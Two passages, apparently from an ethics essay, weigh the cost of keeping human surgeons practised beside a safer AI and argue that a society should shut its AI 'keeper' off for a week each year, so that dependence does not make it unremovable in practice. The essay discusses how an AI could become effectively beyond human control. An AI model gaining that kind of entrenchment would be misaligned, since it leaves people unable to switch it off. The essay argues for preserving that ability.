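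The obvious remedy is for people to keep practicing their skills, but that can lead to deaths. Suppose the AI loses one surgical patient in every 1,000 and human surgeons lose five. A hospital that reserved 1,000 operations a year for human surgeons, so that they kept their skills, would expect four extra deaths. This seems wrong under Goodin's principle, because each of those patients is vulnerable to the hospital's choice and would be safer with the AI. But everyone else is vulnerable to the same choice, since many more people would die if the AI failed and no surgeons were left. The hospital could reduce the harm by reserving simple operations and asking for volunteers, though it would be exploiting people if it used only patients too poor to refuse.

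Republicans have a further reason to accept some of this burden. An off switch does little to check a keeper if people are too afraid to use it. Even if the switch still worked, the keeper would become unremovable in practice once the last people who knew how to run the farms had died. To prevent that, a country could turn its keeper off for a week every year and see what stopped working.
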